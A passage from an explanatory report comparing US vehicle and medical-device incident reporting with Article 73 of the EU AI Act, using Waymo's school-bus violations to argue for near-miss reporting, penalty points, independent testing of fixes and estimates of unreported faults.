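The next table compares three reporting systems. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk AI, so it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

| | US order on automated-vehicle crashes | US medical device reports | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that make or operate the vehicles | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | The provider. A deployer must alert the provider and the authorities |
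| What triggers a report | A crash while the system was driving or had been within the previous 30 seconds | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions likely to cause one if they happen again | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
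| Main deadlines | Five days for the most serious crashes, monthly for many others | 30 days for manufacturers, or five working days if urgent action is needed. Ten working days for hospitals | 15 days, ten for a death, and two for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| Who investigates | NHTSA may, and the NTSB chooses some cases | Usually the manufacturer first. The FDA can ask for more or inspect | The provider first, under the national market surveillance authority |

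The US vehicle order would not have revealed the school-bus problem, because no car hit anyone and Waymo therefore had no crash to report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the first investigation. Koopman points out that the reports came mostly from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while those from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a robotaxi pass a stopped bus. Los Angeles's school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, which is reassuring only if the district has a good way of detecting them.

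Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report only after harm, disruption or a breach of rights. Companies therefore don't have to report near misses, which often reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. The FDA's rule is better in this respect, since a manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if a surgeon notices it in time. But hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that injured nobody, so the manufacturer may not hear about them. The reports also don't include how often people used the device, which is one reason nobody can tell whether adding AI made the TruDi surgical navigation system more dangerous.

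Short reporting deadlines help only if the reports are complete. In 2023, the US crash-reporting order gave companies one day to report a serious crash, and Cruise filed a false account within that time. Companies now have five days. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on the fifth day.

Two requirements in Article 73 could have helped in cases like these. A provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause, which would stop a company from erasing the evidence with a quick update. The authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. The main reporting deadline runs from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident, so a provider can't postpone its report indefinitely while it debates whether the AI was to blame.

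However, the exemptions are broad. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. Article 73 does not apply to most road vehicles. The definitions are also open to interpretation, and in the summer of 2026 people disagreed over whether OpenAI had to report an incident involving the company.

### Proposals for a stricter system

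Soon after the NTSB opened its investigation into the Austin incidents in early 2026, Koopman proposed several changes. States could give driverless cars penalty points, as they do human drivers, and enough points would force a company to stop operating or to avoid the conditions in which its cars perform badly. Companies would set criteria for suspending service, and people outside the company could see and influence those criteria. Federal standards would include basic tests of how the software handles school buses, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings.

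A points system would have given Austin the enforcement power it lacked, but it would have to account for fleet size. If a state suspended a company after ten violations, a company with 3,000 cars would reach the limit long before one with 30, even if the larger company's cars drove much better. Points per thousand stopped buses would be fairer, but the state would then need the company to count the stopped buses its cars meet.

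Koopman accepts that a road test could not prove a car safe. The test would still keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car passed and then broke the same rule in traffic. Texas has a weaker form of prior approval. Since the end of May 2026, companies there have needed state authorisation to carry passengers, but they get it partly by certifying in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law. Waymo could presumably have signed such a statement in good faith in August 2025, before its update caused cars to drive past school buses.

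The British commission's plan for a public safety record for each medical device would let a hospital see problems that others had reported. Austin already keeps a similar record for self-driving cars. According to The Texas Tribune, the city has logged 230 issues since 2023, including near misses and cars that ignored police officers. It recorded only two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, so a regulator that looked only at crashes would have missed most of the issues.

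### What would settle the question

Companies would have to publish dated counts of incidents, including near misses, and of how often their systems faced the same situation. For school buses, they would count every illegal pass and every stopped bus the cars met, before and after each correction. NHTSA could then say whether the November update reduced the rate of illegal passes, instead of only that most incidents came after it.

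An outside team could also test the correction before a company declares the fault fixed. Suppose that cars with the faulty software passed one stopped bus in 50 (an invented rate), and the company says it has cut that to one in 500. By the rule for rare failures, the team would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the claim is true. With a real bus on a test track and an encounter every five minutes, that would take just over three working weeks. The team would have to vary the lights, the weather and the position of the children, and keep some of the tests secret so that the company could not tune its software to them. It should repeat a shorter version after later updates, because an update to something else caused the original fault.

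The number of faults a company never reports is harder to measure. A regulator could estimate it by comparing the company's records with an independent source, such as the cameras on Austin's buses. If the cameras recorded 20 illegal passes and the company had logged 15 of them, its monitoring probably finds about three-quarters of such incidents. If the company logged 60 passes in total, there were probably about 80. This estimate would be too low if the company were more likely to detect passes of buses with cameras, for instance because it receives tickets for them in the post.

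If checks like these showed that companies find most of their faults and that most fixes keep working, the case for early release would be much stronger, at least for faults that cause near misses long before they cause deaths. If companies turned out to overlook or withhold many faults, or if their first fixes often failed, regulators would have good reason to demand more proof before release and to restrict a system until someone independent had confirmed the fix.
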